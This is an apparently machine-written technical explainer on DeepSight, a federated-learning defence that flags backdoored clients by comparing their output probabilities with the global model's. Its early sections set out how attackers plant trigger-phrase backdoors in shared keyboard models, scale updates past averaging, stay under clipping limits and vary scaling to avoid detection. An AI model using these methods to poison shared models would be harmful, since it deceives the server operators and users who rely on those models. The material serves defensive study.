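# Detecting backdoored clients in federated learning by comparing their output probabilities with the global model

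## Federated learning, backdoors and the server's problem

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. A central server coordinates many clients, such as phones, hospitals or household devices. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back the changed copy, but not the data, and the server combines the copies. Because the server cannot check what a client trained on, a malicious client can teach the shared model a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor. *DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to find such clients, partly by comparing the probabilities each client's model assigns to its possible answers with those of the shared model it started from.

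The standard algorithm for federated learning comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google, and phone keyboards were one of their motivating cases. What a person types helps a model learn to predict the next word, but it includes passwords and private messages that few people would want to upload.

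### One round of federated averaging

Training runs in rounds. In round $t$:

1. The server picks $N$ clients and sends each of them the current global model, $G_t$.
2. Each client $k$ trains that model on its own data, usually for a few passes, and ends up with a local model $W_{t,k}$.
3. The client returns its local model or, equivalently, its update $W_{t,k} - G_t$, the difference between the two sets of parameters.
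4. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the global model:

$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(W_{t,k} - G_t\right)$$

The original version weights each client by the size of its dataset. Researchers studying backdoors mostly drop the weights, as Rieger and colleagues do, because a malicious client could lie about how much data it has.

Averaging the parameters of neural networks does not work in general. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit recognisers on separate sets of 600 images. When the two networks started from different random parameters, their average performed badly. When they started from the same parameters, the average fitted the full training set better than either network did alone. This is why every round of federated learning starts by sending all clients the same model.

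The usual test bed for keyboards uses Reddit posts, with each user representing one client. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) kept 83,293 users with an average of 247 posts each, limited the vocabulary to the 50,000 most frequent words, and drew 100 clients per round. Rieger and colleagues copied this set-up.

The models in question are classifiers. For a given input, the last layer of the network produces a raw score $z_i$ for each possible answer, or class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

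$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1, so a model can raise one of them only by lowering others. In a word predictor, every word in the vocabulary is a class. Rieger and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network with a three-word vocabulary. It gives "go" a probability of 0.01, "bad" 0.13 and "delicious" 0.86, so the keyboard suggests "delicious". Raw scores of 0, 2.56 and 4.45 would produce roughly these probabilities.

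### What a backdoor is

Suppose somebody wants to advertise the restaurants of Astoria, a neighbourhood in New York. They would like every phone that runs the shared keyboard model to suggest "delicious" after the words "pasta from astoria tastes", and to behave as before on everything else. That is a backdoor. The phrase is the trigger, and "delicious" is the target label. If $I$ is the set of inputs that carry the trigger, $c^*$ the target label and $f(G, x)$ the answer of model $G$ to input $x$, the attacker wants

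$$f(G_{t+1}, x) = \begin{cases} c^* & \text{if } x \in I \\ f(G_t, x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The share of triggered inputs that get the target label is the attack success rate.

The example comes from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who also tested a backdoor that made a keyboard complete "search online using" with "Bing". Triggers like these are ordinary text that some user will eventually type unprompted, so the attacker never has to touch the victim's phone. Many image backdoors, by contrast, rely on a small pixel pattern that someone must add to the picture before the model processes it.

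To plant the backdoor, an attacker trains a local model on a mixture of normal and poisoned samples. For the keyboard, Bagdasaryan and colleagues took ordinary text sequences and overwrote the end of each with the trigger sentence and the chosen last word. The poisoned-data rate is the share of a malicious client's training samples that are poisoned, so a client with 300 normal sentences and 100 poisoned ones has a rate of 25%. The poisoned-model rate is the share of clients that are malicious. Both rates vary a good deal between published experiments. Rieger and colleagues mostly used a poisoned-data rate of 50% and a poisoned-model rate of 25% in their tests on network traffic, while *Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 20% and 30% respectively by default.

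### Scaling and clipping

Poisoning the data alone works badly, because the server averages. One malicious update among 100 enters the new global model at a hundredth of its size, and honest clients soon train away what is left of it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues got round this by scaling. Say the attacker has trained a backdoored model $X$ and wants it to become the next global model. Late in training the honest updates roughly cancel one another out, so a single attacker can submit

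$$G_t + N\,(X - G_t).$$

In the averaging formula, the factor $N$ cancels the $1/N$, which leaves $G_{t+1} \approx X$. If $N_A$ malicious clients attack together, each needs a factor of only $N/N_A$.

In a single round, one client that scaled its update raised the attack success rate to almost 100%, while plain data poisoning failed to introduce the backdoor. In a word-prediction task with about 80,000 participants, 8 clients that scaled their updates achieved a 50% success rate over repeated rounds. It is less clear how many clients plain data poisoning would have needed, because the paper's introduction gives 400 and its results section gives 2.5% of participants, or about 2,000. Both figures are at least 50 times the number of scaling clients.

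Scaling has an obvious weakness, which is that it makes updates long. A server can respond by clipping, that is, by shrinking any update whose length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a limit $S$. It multiplies the update by

$$\min\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert W_{t,k} - G_t \rVert}\right).$$

If an update of length 5 is scaled up tenfold to 50, a limit of 5 shrinks it back to its original length. Honest updates get shorter as the model improves, so no fixed limit suits a whole training run. Rieger and colleagues therefore set the limit $S$ in each round to the median length of that round's updates.

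An attacker who knows the clipping limit can keep a backdoored update just below it, and clipping will not remove the backdoor. Clipping does stop the attacker from gaining influence simply by scaling up the update. This pushes the attacker to train the backdoor harder, which leaves more traces. If the backdoor is well trained, the server still needs a way to find and exclude the malicious clients.

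### What the attacker and the server can do

Rieger and colleagues assume an attacker who fully controls $N_A < N/2$ clients, including their data, their training procedure and the parameters they return. The attacker also knows which defence the server runs and its settings, but cannot tamper with the server or see honest clients' data or updates. The attack must leave the shared model as accurate as before on normal inputs, because a server operator who notices a problem can repeat the round with other clients until it goes away, even without knowing who caused it.

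The server sees every client's update but has no training or test data, so it cannot do the simplest check, which is to run each local model on known examples and look at its mistakes.

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark, assumes a weaker attacker, who holds 10% of the clients and does not know how the server combines their updates. This may well be closer to a real keyboard with millions of users, where it is hard to imagine an attacker controlling nearly half the phones. Still, a defence that works only while its design stays secret isn't worth much, so the stronger attacker is the safer one to test against. Both papers assume that the server lacks clean data.

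### Why excluding outliers goes wrong

In many filtering defences, the server measures how far each update lies from the rest and drops the outliers, because training on a backdoor should pull an update away from the honest ones. Krum, an early and much-tested rule, keeps only the one local model that lies closest to a given fraction of the others, while Multi-Krum keeps several.

But honest clients differ too. McMahan and colleagues treat this as a defining feature of federated learning, because the data on one person's phone are never representative of the data on all phones. Such data are called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). The form that matters most here is label skew, where some clients have far more of certain labels than others do. Ye and colleagues give the example of a specialist hospital, whose data mostly cover the diseases it treats. Experimenters simulate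 label skew by dividing each label's samples among clients in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ sets how uneven the shares are. Ye and colleagues treat 0.5 as moderately skewed and 0.1 as highly skewed.

In keyboard data, label skew could come from a restaurant reviewer who types "delicious" forty times a day. The reviewer's update will be far from most other clients' updates for an innocent reason, but a rule based only on distance cannot distinguish it from a malicious one.

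*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) showed that defences against backdoors can also exclude honest clients with unusual data. In one experiment, the attacker labelled pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, while ten honest clients held some of the same pictures with the correct label, "airplane". Krum never selected an honest client that held the Southwest pictures. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several of these clients were in the same round. In a second experiment, 90 clients had evenly mixed data and one honest client had 588 extra pictures of another airline's planes. Krum kept out both the backdoor and that client, and the finished model was poor at recognising the client's planes. With no defence, the model recognised those planes better but also learned the backdoor.

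This damage can occur without an attack. In a run with no malicious clients, Rieger and colleagues found that Krum's accuracy stalled at 60%, while plain averaging came close to 100%. Their word-prediction test with 10 malicious clients is perhaps more informative, because the defence stopped the attack but still excluded many honest clients. FLGuard, which groups updates and rejects those outside the main group, reduced the attack success rate to zero, but only 20.4% of the clients it excluded were malicious. In a round of 100 clients, that amounts to 10 attackers and 39 honest clients. Overall accuracy fell only from 22.6% to 21.7%, but an average over everyone is a poor measure of how well the model serves the people whose updates the server rejected.

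Newer defences still reject many honest clients. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) tested several defences against attacks designed to look ordinary, on image data with only mild skew ($\alpha = 0.9$). Multi-Krum rejected 51% of honest updates. AlignIns, which compares the directions of updates, rejected between 52% and 65%, and FLAME, the later version of FLGuard, rejected between 18% and 26%. Against one of the attacks, Multi-Krum rejected only 43% of malicious updates, so it was more likely to reject an honest client than an attacker. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) reports a false-positive rate below 10% for its own method and 31–32% for its closest competitor.

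Label skew also helps attackers hide. Ye and colleagues tested nine defences, not including DeepSight, and found that skew greatly weakened them. At $\alpha = 0.1$, attacks still succeeded 92% of the time against FLAME, one of the better performers. They then tested the maximum skew, where each honest client held a single label, and had the attacker relabel unusual images. Honest and malicious clients were then both assigning one label to images no other client had, and eight of the nine defences failed.

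The ninth was FoolsGold, which reverses the usual logic by treating updates that are too similar to one another as suspicious, on the theory that attackers share a goal and honest people don't. It worked perfectly in Rieger and colleagues' word-prediction test as well. On traffic from household devices it failed, with an attack success rate of 100%, probably because smart plugs and weather stations behave much alike, which makes their honest updates similar too. So neither unusual difference from other updates nor unusual similarity to them is a reliable sign of malice.

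*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of the field, recommends filtering less aggressively when clients' data differ, and combining this with limits on the size of updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues went further and argued that a federated server should be designed to accept unusual local models, since learning from unusual data is the reason for training this way.

Rieger and colleagues instead tried to give the server better information. They group clients with similar data, so people who write about the same topic form one group and a person with a very peculiar style forms a group of one. If the server could recover these groups from the models alone, it could judge each group by what its members had trained on and would no longer penalize clients for being unusual.

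Rieger and colleagues proposed output probabilities as one sign of this. Training on "pasta from astoria tastes delicious" raises the probability of "delicious" after that phrase. It also raises the word's probability slightly after other phrases, and this effect grows with the word's frequency in the training data. If half of a malicious client's data is poisoned, half of its training labels come from the five words of that sentence, out of a vocabulary of 50,000. The server can look for the resulting shift by dividing a local model's probabilities by the global model's, a measure called the division difference. The restaurant reviewer's model would also give "delicious" a higher probability, so the measure can at best suggest which clients trained on similar data, and the server needs a further rule to decide which groups to exclude.

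## How the client-to-global probability ratio is calculated

The division difference compares a local model with the global model one class at a time. Let $f(s; W)_i$ be the probability that model $W$ gives to class $i$ on input $s$. For client $k$ in round $t$, Rieger and colleagues feed both models $M$ probe inputs $s_1, \dots, s_M$ and average the ratios:

$$\mathrm{DDif}_{t,k,i} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{f(s_m;\,W_{t,k})_i}{f(s_m;\,G_t)_i}$$

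Despite its name, the division difference is a ratio and involves no subtraction. If a client returned the global model unchanged, all its division differences would be 1. A value of 2 for the word "delicious" means the local model's probability for that word was, on average, twice the global model's.

The server has no real data, so it makes up its inputs at random. In each round it does the following:

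1. It generates 20,000 random inputs from a fixed seed, in whatever shape the model accepts.
2. It runs the global model on all of them and records the probabilities.
3. It runs every local model on the same 20,000 inputs, divides class by class, and averages. Each client now has a list with one number per class, so 10 numbers for a ten-class image recogniser and about 50,000 for the keyboard model.
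4. It groups the clients by these lists, using a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN, which looks for dense clumps of points and works out for itself how many there are.
5. It repeats the whole procedure with a second and a third seed.

The server groups the clients separately for each of the three seeds. For each seed, it gives every pair of clients a distance of 0 if they are in the same group and 1 otherwise, and then it averages the three distances. Two clients that share a group under two of the seeds therefore have a distance of 1/3. Averaging prevents a single unlucky draw of inputs from determining the grouping. DeepSight then averages these distances with two more sets, one based on the angles between updates and one on normalized update energies (the share of a client's output-layer change that falls on each class).

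All models need to receive the same inputs within a seed. If client A's model ran on one batch of noise and client B's on another, their ratios could differ even if the two models were identical.

The step from groups to distances is easy to get wrong. Dao and colleagues found mistakes in this function in the code of 3DFed, an attack designed to get past such defences. The mistakes made DeepSight much worse at detecting malicious updates, which made the attack look better. Another possible mistake comes from how HDBSCAN handles clients that it leaves out of every group. The standard library labels all of them −1, so a program that only checks whether two labels match would treat them as one group.

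### A worked example

This example shows the arithmetic with three classes and two inputs. Clients A and B are honest and have similar data. Client C has trained its model with a backdoor whose target label is class 3.

| Model | Probabilities on input 1 | Probabilities on input 2 | Division differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.60 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Client A | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.15, 0.30, 0.55 | 0.775, 1.417, 0.958 |
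| Client B | 0.42, 0.38, 0.20 | 0.16, 0.28, 0.56 | 0.820, 1.333, 0.967 |
| Client C | 0.30, 0.15, 0.55 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 0.425, 0.375, 2.125 |

For client C and class 3, the ratio is 0.55/0.20 = 2.75 on the first input and 0.90/0.60 = 1.5 on the second. The average is 2.125.

To compare two clients, the server treats their lists as points in space and measures the straight-line distance between them, which is HDBSCAN's default. For A and B this gives

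$$\sqrt{(0.775-0.820)^2 + (1.417-1.333)^2 + (0.958-0.967)^2} \approx 0.10.$$

The distance from A to C is about 1.60, and from B to C about 1.55. C is roughly sixteen times as far from A as B is, so A and B form a natural pair.

On the second input, all four models give class 3 the highest probability. A server that compared only the predicted classes would find no difference between the models, even though in client C's model the probabilities of the other two classes have fallen to a quarter of what they were.

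Like the restaurant reviewer, an honest client whose data contained mostly class 3 could produce the same list as C.

### Ratios on one input and ratios on average

A model's probabilities add up to 1, and this limits what the ratios can do. Write $p_i$ for the global model's probability of class $i$ on some input, $q_i$ for the local model's, and $r_i = q_i/p_i$ for the ratio. Then

$$\sum_i p_i\, r_i = \sum_i q_i = 1.$$

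On any single input, the weighted average of the ratios is exactly 1, with the global probabilities as weights. For client C on the first input, the calculation is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2.75 = 1. If a backdoor raises the target label's ratio above 1, the ratio for at least one other class must therefore be below 1 on that input.

The same does not hold for the division differences, because the weights change from one input to the next. Suppose there are two classes, and the global model outputs (0.9, 0.1) on one input and (0.1, 0.9) on another. A local model that outputs (0.5, 0.5) both times has ratios of 0.56 and 5 on the first input, and 5 and 0.56 on the second. Averaged over the two inputs, both division differences are 2.78, even though the local model favours neither class.

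The reverse can happen too. If the global model gives (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and the local model gives (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), both division differences are 0.875.

In the first case the local model was less sure of its answers than the global model, and in the second it was more sure. The division difference therefore depends on both which labels the client's training favoured and how confident the model was afterwards. Two clients with the same mix of labels could have different values just because one trained for longer. A high value for one class is also hard to interpret on its own, so the server has to look at the pattern across classes.

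### Why tiny probabilities dominate

Suppose the global model gives a class a probability of 0.001 on one input, and the local model gives it 0.05. The ratio is 0.05 / 0.001 = 50. An increase of the same size from 0.5 to 0.549 gives a ratio of 1.098.

A single ratio of 50 can greatly raise an average. Suppose the global and local models both give the class a probability of 0.2 on each of 99 other inputs. The division difference over the 100 inputs is then (99 + 50)/100 = 1.49, and all of the increase above 1 comes from one input. Averaging each model's probabilities before dividing would give 1.002.

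Increases in a class's probability can also affect the ratio far more than decreases. The ratio is 1 when the client and global model agree and cannot go below 0, so a decrease can lower it by at most 1. An increase can raise it to $1/p_i$, which is 1,000 if the global probability $p_i$ is 0.001. The distance between two clients therefore depends mostly on which improbable classes each has made more probable.

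Ratios can be extreme in word prediction because most words have very low probabilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the average probability of a word is 0.00002, and the typical word gets less because a few words take most of the total. If the global model gives a word a probability of 0.00002 and the client's model gives it 0.001, the ratio is 50, but the keyboard will almost certainly still not suggest the word. The model of a client who writes about orchids might have very large ratios for a few botanical terms and ordinary ones for everything else.

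The ratio is useful because it magnifies small changes that a plain difference of probabilities would barely show, such as a slight rise in the probability of "delicious" after phrases where the global model gave it a very low probability. But it also magnifies random jitter in the probabilities of rare words, and the formula can't distinguish the two.

Averaging over more inputs reduces the random error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs. With 20,000 inputs, the error is about 1/141 of the spread of the individual ratios. If the ratios for a word typically varied by 2, the error would be about 0.014. But if a few inputs produce ratios in the hundreds, the spread is much larger, and 20,000 inputs may not be enough to give a stable average. This is presumably one reason to try three seeds.

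In the worst case, the global probability rounds to zero and the server divides by zero. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds anything below roughly $10^{-45}$ to zero, and softmax produces such a number when one class's raw score is about 104 below the highest. A single infinite ratio makes the whole average infinite, and 0/0 gives NaN (not a number). The published formula has no safeguard against this, so an implementer would need to add one, such as a small minimum for the global probability.

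### What the other comparisons would lose

One could compare a local model with the global model more simply, by subtracting probabilities. But then the global model would drop out of the comparison between clients. If client A's change is $q^A_i - p_i$ and client B's is $q^B_i - p_i$, the difference between the two changes is just $q^A_i - q^B_i$. With ratios the global model stays in, because

$$\mathrm{DDif}_{A,i} - \mathrm{DDif}_{B,i} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{q^A_{i,m} - q^B_{i,m}}{p_{i,m}}.$$

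Dividing by the global model's probabilities is equivalent to comparing the two clients' probabilities directly and giving a disagreement about a class more weight when the global model's probability for that class is lower.

A more standard choice would be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

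The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence combines the same ratios into a single number. Suppose the global model gives three classes a probability of 1/3 each, while one client's model gives them (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and another's gives them (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). Both clients have a KL divergence of 0.059 from the global model, so a server that used only this number could not distinguish them. Their ratios are (1.5, 0.75, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.75, 1.5), which are a Euclidean distance of 1.06 apart because the first client favours class 1 and the second favours class 3.

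The server could avoid this problem by calculating the divergence between each pair of local models instead. That would distinguish the two clients, but with 100 clients the server would have to compare 4,950 pairs on every input, and the divergence still wouldn't show which classes caused the difference.

A difference in loss has a similar defect, because it depends on only one class's ratio. The usual training loss on an input is $-\ln$ of the probability that the model gives to the correct label $y$, so subtracting the global model's loss from the local model's gives $-\ln(q_y/p_y)$. In the worked example, if class 1 were the correct label for the first input, client C's loss would be 0.51 higher than the global model's. A model that output (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) would show the same increase, although it moved the probability to class 2 rather than class 3. A more serious defect is that the calculation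 requires the correct label, which a random input does not have.

### Scaling an update changes its ratios

Attackers scale their updates, so a measure that scaling didn't change would be convenient. The division difference changes under scaling, contrary to what Rieger and colleagues state, as a small example shows.

Suppose training changes the raw score of class $i$ by $\delta_i$ on some input. Putting this into the softmax formula and dividing by the global probability gives

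$$r_i = \frac{e^{\delta_i}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{\delta_j}}.$$

Suppose the global model gives each of three classes a probability of 1/3, and a client changes only the output layer's biases, the constants added to the raw scores. It adds (0, 0, ln 2) to them. The exponentials of these changes are 1, 1 and 2, and the denominator is 4/3, so the ratios are (0.75, 0.75, 1.5). If the client doubles its update, the exponentials become 1, 1 and 4, the denominator becomes 2, and the ratios become (0.5, 0.5, 2).

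| Update multiplied by | Ratio, class 1 | Ratio, class 2 | Ratio, class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 2.99 |

The third ratio approaches 3 but cannot exceed it, because the client's probability is at most 1 and the global model's is 1/3. A bias shifts the scores by the same amount on every input, so these ratios do not depend on the input and are also the division differences.

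The claim appears in the paper's security discussion (section VII), which cites two theorems to show that scaling affects neither the division differences nor the threshold exceedings. But the first theorem and its proof in the appendix are about normalized update energies, and there is no proof for division differences. The theorem is correct for the energies. In the example above, all of the output-layer change falls on class 3 whether or not the client doubles it, so the shares are (0, 0, 1) both times. The second theorem follows from the first because threshold exceedings depend only on these energies. Elsewhere the paper correctly lists the energies, the cosine distances and the threshold exceedings as the measures that withstand scaling, so section VII probably uses the abbreviation for division differences (DDifs) by mistake in place of the one for the energies (NEUPs).

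The slip matters somewhat, because the attack the paper uses throughout includes scaling. Malicious clients scale their updates by up to $N/N_A$, which is 4 when 25 of 100 clients are malicious, but keep each update no longer than the attacker is willing to risk. DeepSight filters before it clips, so it calculates the ratios from the scaled models.

Scaling up is unlikely to help an attacker avoid notice, since it pushes the ratios further from 1 and usually further from those of honest clients. Scaling down may help more because it pulls every ratio towards 1, but it also weakens the backdoor. An attacker with many clients could also give each a different scaling factor, so that copies of the same backdoored model no longer have the same ratios.

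For small updates, most of the effect would disappear if the server compared directions instead of distances. When the $\delta_i$ are small,

$$r_i \approx 1 + \delta_i - \sum_j p_j\,\delta_j,$$

so multiplying all the score changes by some factor multiplies each ratio's deviation from 1 by about the same factor. The list of deviations gets longer or shorter but keeps its direction. Clients A and B in the worked example are a case of this. B's probabilities moved exactly four fifths as far as A's in every class and on both inputs, and so did its division differences. Measured by angle, the two clients would be identical. Measured by straight-line distance, they are 0.10 apart, and if A's probabilities had moved twice as far, A would have ended up 0.48 from its old position, about five times its distance from B.

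Rieger and colleagues feed the plain values to the clustering algorithm, so the length of an update affects the grouping. One of their results is consistent with this. On traffic from a smart weather station, grouping by division differences alone found all of the malicious models when the attacker trained with a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.01, but none at a rate of about 0.00003. Grouping by angles between updates and grouping by normalized update energies, which both ignore length, found every malicious model at both rates, as did the full defence. This is not a clean test of scaling, because a lower learning rate changes more than the length of an update. But steps some 300 times smaller should give a much shorter update, and a factor of at most 4 could not restore its length.

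### What the calculation costs

Calculating the division differences is the slowest part of DeepSight. When Rieger and colleagues timed a round of 100 word-prediction models with 20 million parameters each, the whole defence took 6.02 minutes, and the division differences took 5.7 minutes of that, or 95%. Calculating the distances between all pairs of clients took less than a second.

Three seeds with 20,000 inputs each require 60,000 runs per model, or about 6 million runs for 100 local models and the global one. A keyboard model produces about 50,000 probabilities per run, so the server has to calculate about 300 billion ratios per round.

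The time grows in proportion to the number of clients. At 3.4 seconds per client, a round of 1,000 clients would take 57 minutes. The time to compute pairwise distances grows with the square of the number of clients, so ten times as many clients would take 100 times as long, but still less than two minutes. The time also adds up over a long training run. The word-prediction experiment started from a model that had already gone through 5,000 rounds, and checking all of them at 5.7 minutes each would have taken almost 20 days.

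These times come from experimental code that processed models one at a time. The calculations for different clients and seeds are independent, so a server could split the work for 100 clients into 300 separate jobs. Rieger and colleagues estimate that this could cut the running time by a factor of 300, which would reduce 5.7 minutes to just over a second. That assumes 300 processors, each as fast as the original machine, which had four graphics cards. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025), which presents another defence that inspects each client's model, also reports a running time proportional to the number of clients and suggests running the work in parallel.

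The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how long the calculation takes. DeepSight took 1.06 minutes for 10 image recognisers with 9 million parameters each, or 6.4 seconds per client, compared with 3.6 seconds for the much larger word predictors. An image network applies the same parameters at many positions in the picture, so each run involves more arithmetic than you would expect from its size. For 100 small models of device traffic, with 300,000 parameters each, the defence took 1.15 minutes, or about 0.7 seconds per client.

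An independent measurement gave a similar result. *MARS* (2025), which proposes a competing defence, timed nine methods on image recognition with 20 clients per round. DeepSight was the slowest at 101.69 seconds, or about 5 seconds per client. The next slowest took 39.19 seconds, FLAME took 3.87, and plain averaging took 2.07.

Absolute times from different papers are not comparable. Multi-Krum took 28.87 seconds in that test, but *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) reports 0.4 to 0.5 seconds for Multi-Krum and several newer defences on a smaller image network. Dao and colleagues measured 0.33 to 0.58 seconds for plain averaging and seven other ways of combining updates, but did not time DeepSight. Differences in code and hardware probably explain much of the gap. Comparisons within a single test are more reliable. In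 the first test, DeepSight took about 49 times as long as plain averaging and 26 times as long as FLAME, which uses only the updates and doesn't need to run a model.

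## Why similar training data produce similar ratios

Grouping clients by their division differences makes sense only if the ratios depend on what the clients trained on. Rieger and colleagues argue for this in three steps:

1. All clients start the round from the same global model.
2. Training on a label raises that label's probability on other inputs as well, even unrelated ones.
3. Clients with similar labels therefore shift the model's outputs in similar ways, so their ratios to the global model's outputs are similar too.

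Federated averaging is designed so that clients start each round from the same global model. If they started from different models, their ratios would differ before any training. A client that returned its model a round late would cause this problem, because the server would divide the client's output probabilities by those of a newer global model than the one the client had trained.

The second step needs more support. Rieger and colleagues support it by citing earlier research on backdoors, and it also follows from how classifiers train.

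Even if all three steps are correct, they show only that similar data produce similar ratios. Separating attackers from honest clients also requires that different data produce different ratios, and most of the difficulty is in meeting this second requirement.

### From label shares to output biases

Written in terms of the raw scores $z_i$, the training loss $-\ln p_y$ on a sample with correct label $y$ is

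$$L = -z_y + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j},$$

and its derivative with respect to the score of class $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbb{1}[i = y],$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct label and 0 for every other class. The derivative is simply the prediction minus the label. Suppose "delicious" is the correct next word and the model gives it a probability of 0.01. The derivative is then −0.99 for "delicious", and the derivatives for all the other words add up to +0.99.

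The output layer calculates each score as $z_i = b_i + w_i \cdot h(x)$. Here $b_i$ is the bias of class $i$, $w_i$ its list of weights, and $h(x)$ the list of features that the last hidden layer produces for input $x$. The bias enters the score unchanged, so it has the same derivative as the score. Gradient descent moves every parameter against its derivative, by an amount proportional to the learning rate $\eta$. Averaged over a client's data, one step changes the bias by

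$$\Delta b_i = \eta\,(d_i - \bar p_i),$$

where $d_i$ is the share of the client's samples that have label $i$, and $\bar p_i$ is the mean probability that the model gives to class $i$ on the client's data. The bias goes up if the label is more common in the client's data than the model predicts, and down if it is less common. Over all classes, the changes add up to zero.

Chen and Vikalo (2023), in *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling*, derived a similar formula for a different purpose, which was to let a server pick out clients with balanced data. They write $\varepsilon_c$ for the average probability that the model gives to class $c$ on samples that have some other label. After $R$ passes over the data, the expected change is

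$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta b_i] = \eta R\left(d_i \sum_c \varepsilon_c - \varepsilon_i\right).$$

An untrained model with $C$ classes guesses at random, so every $\varepsilon_c$ is $1/C$ and the expression reduces to $\eta R\,(d_i - 1/C)$. For simplicity, the formula uses the same $\varepsilon_c$ for every sample regardless of its correct label, although an image model may well confuse cats with dogs more often than with trucks.

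The step from biases to ratios is short. Take three classes and a global model that gives each a probability of 1/3. A client's labels have shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and its total step (the learning rate times the number of steps) is 1. If only the biases change, the scores shift by

$$(0.8 - 0.333,\; 0.1 - 0.333,\; 0.1 - 0.333) = (0.467,\, -0.233,\, -0.233).$$

The exponentials of these shifts are 1.595, 0.792 and 0.792, and their average is 1.059. Dividing each by the average gives ratios of about (1.51, 0.75, 0.75). A second client with the same label shares would have the same ratios. A client with shares of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 would have ratios of (0.75, 1.51, 0.75), a distance of 1.07 from the first client's.

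### How the shift reaches other inputs

Because a bias acts equally on every input, part of the effect reaches any input the server cares to try. The weights behave differently, because their derivatives also contain the features of the training samples. Combining the two, a training step changes the score of class $i$ on some other input $x^*$ by

$$\delta_i(x^*) = \eta \cdot \operatorname*{mean}_{(x,y)}\Big[\big(\mathbb{1}[i = y] - p_i(x)\big)\big(1 + h(x)\cdot h(x^*)\big)\Big].$$

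The 1 in the second bracket comes from the bias. The product $h(x)\cdot h(x^*)$ comes from the weights and measures how much the two inputs activate the same features. If this overlap is about the same value $\kappa$ for all of the client's samples, the score changes by about $(1+\kappa)$ times the change in the bias, so the weights only amplify the effect of the biases.

Chen and Vikalo (2024) simulate a client's training with nearly the same rule in *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning*. They leave out the 1 and multiply the change in the bias by only the sum of the squared average features.

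Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If the last hidden layer uses ReLU, no feature is negative, so the overlap is at least zero. Each training sample then pushes the scores on $x^*$ in the same direction as its own scores. With Tanh, another activation function, features range from −1 to 1, so the overlap can fall below −1. If it does, a sample labeled "delicious" would make "delicious" less probable on $x^*$.

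Chen and Vikalo compared several ways to recover the labels in a client's training batch from the client's update, and their results show how much the sign of the features can matter. An older method, LLG+, relies on non-negative features. On pictures of house numbers, it recovered 98% of the labels when the network used ReLU but 6% when it used Tanh. Their own method uses the biases and recovered every label in both cases.

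However, ReLU does not guarantee that the shift has the expected sign. Samples that resemble $x^*$ count for more in the average, so if $x^*$ mostly resembles the client's samples with other labels, the probability of label $i$ can fall even though label $i$ is common in the client's data. In effect, the server observes the client's label shares weighted by how closely the samples with each label resemble the input.

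All this assumes that only the output layer changes. In reality the hidden layers change too, and the features of $x^*$ change with them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on language models that refuse harmless requests, restates a general formula by Ren and Sutherland that covers this case. For a small training step on a sample $x$ with label $y$,

$$\Delta \ln p(x^*) \approx -\eta\, A(x^*)\, K(x^*, x)\, \big(p(x) - e_y\big).$$

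The left-hand side is the change in each class's log probability, which is the logarithm of the ratio on that input. The last bracket is again the prediction minus the label, where $e_y$ is a list with a 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere. The matrix $A$ subtracts a weighted average so that the new probabilities still add up to 1. The matrix $K$, called the neural tangent kernel, describes how much a parameter change that moves the scores on $x$ also moves the scores on $x^*$.

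If only the output layer trains, $K$ is the same number, $1 + h(x)\cdot h(x^*)$, for every class, and no terms link different classes. If the hidden layers also train, training on one label can raise the score of another. The simple account therefore works best when the hidden layers change little during a round. The approximation also ignores terms that grow with the square of the learning rate, so it only roughly describes a client that trains for several passes.

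*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to training that lowers an answer's probability. The effect can spread to other examples, by an amount that depends partly on how confident the model already is about them.

Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025) measured the effect on real photos in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*. They trained an image recogniser on a set of photos in which cats and trucks were overrepresented, then ran it on 500 test photos of each class. On photos of horses, its average probabilities were 0.57 for "horse", 0.22 for "cat" and 0.07 for "truck".

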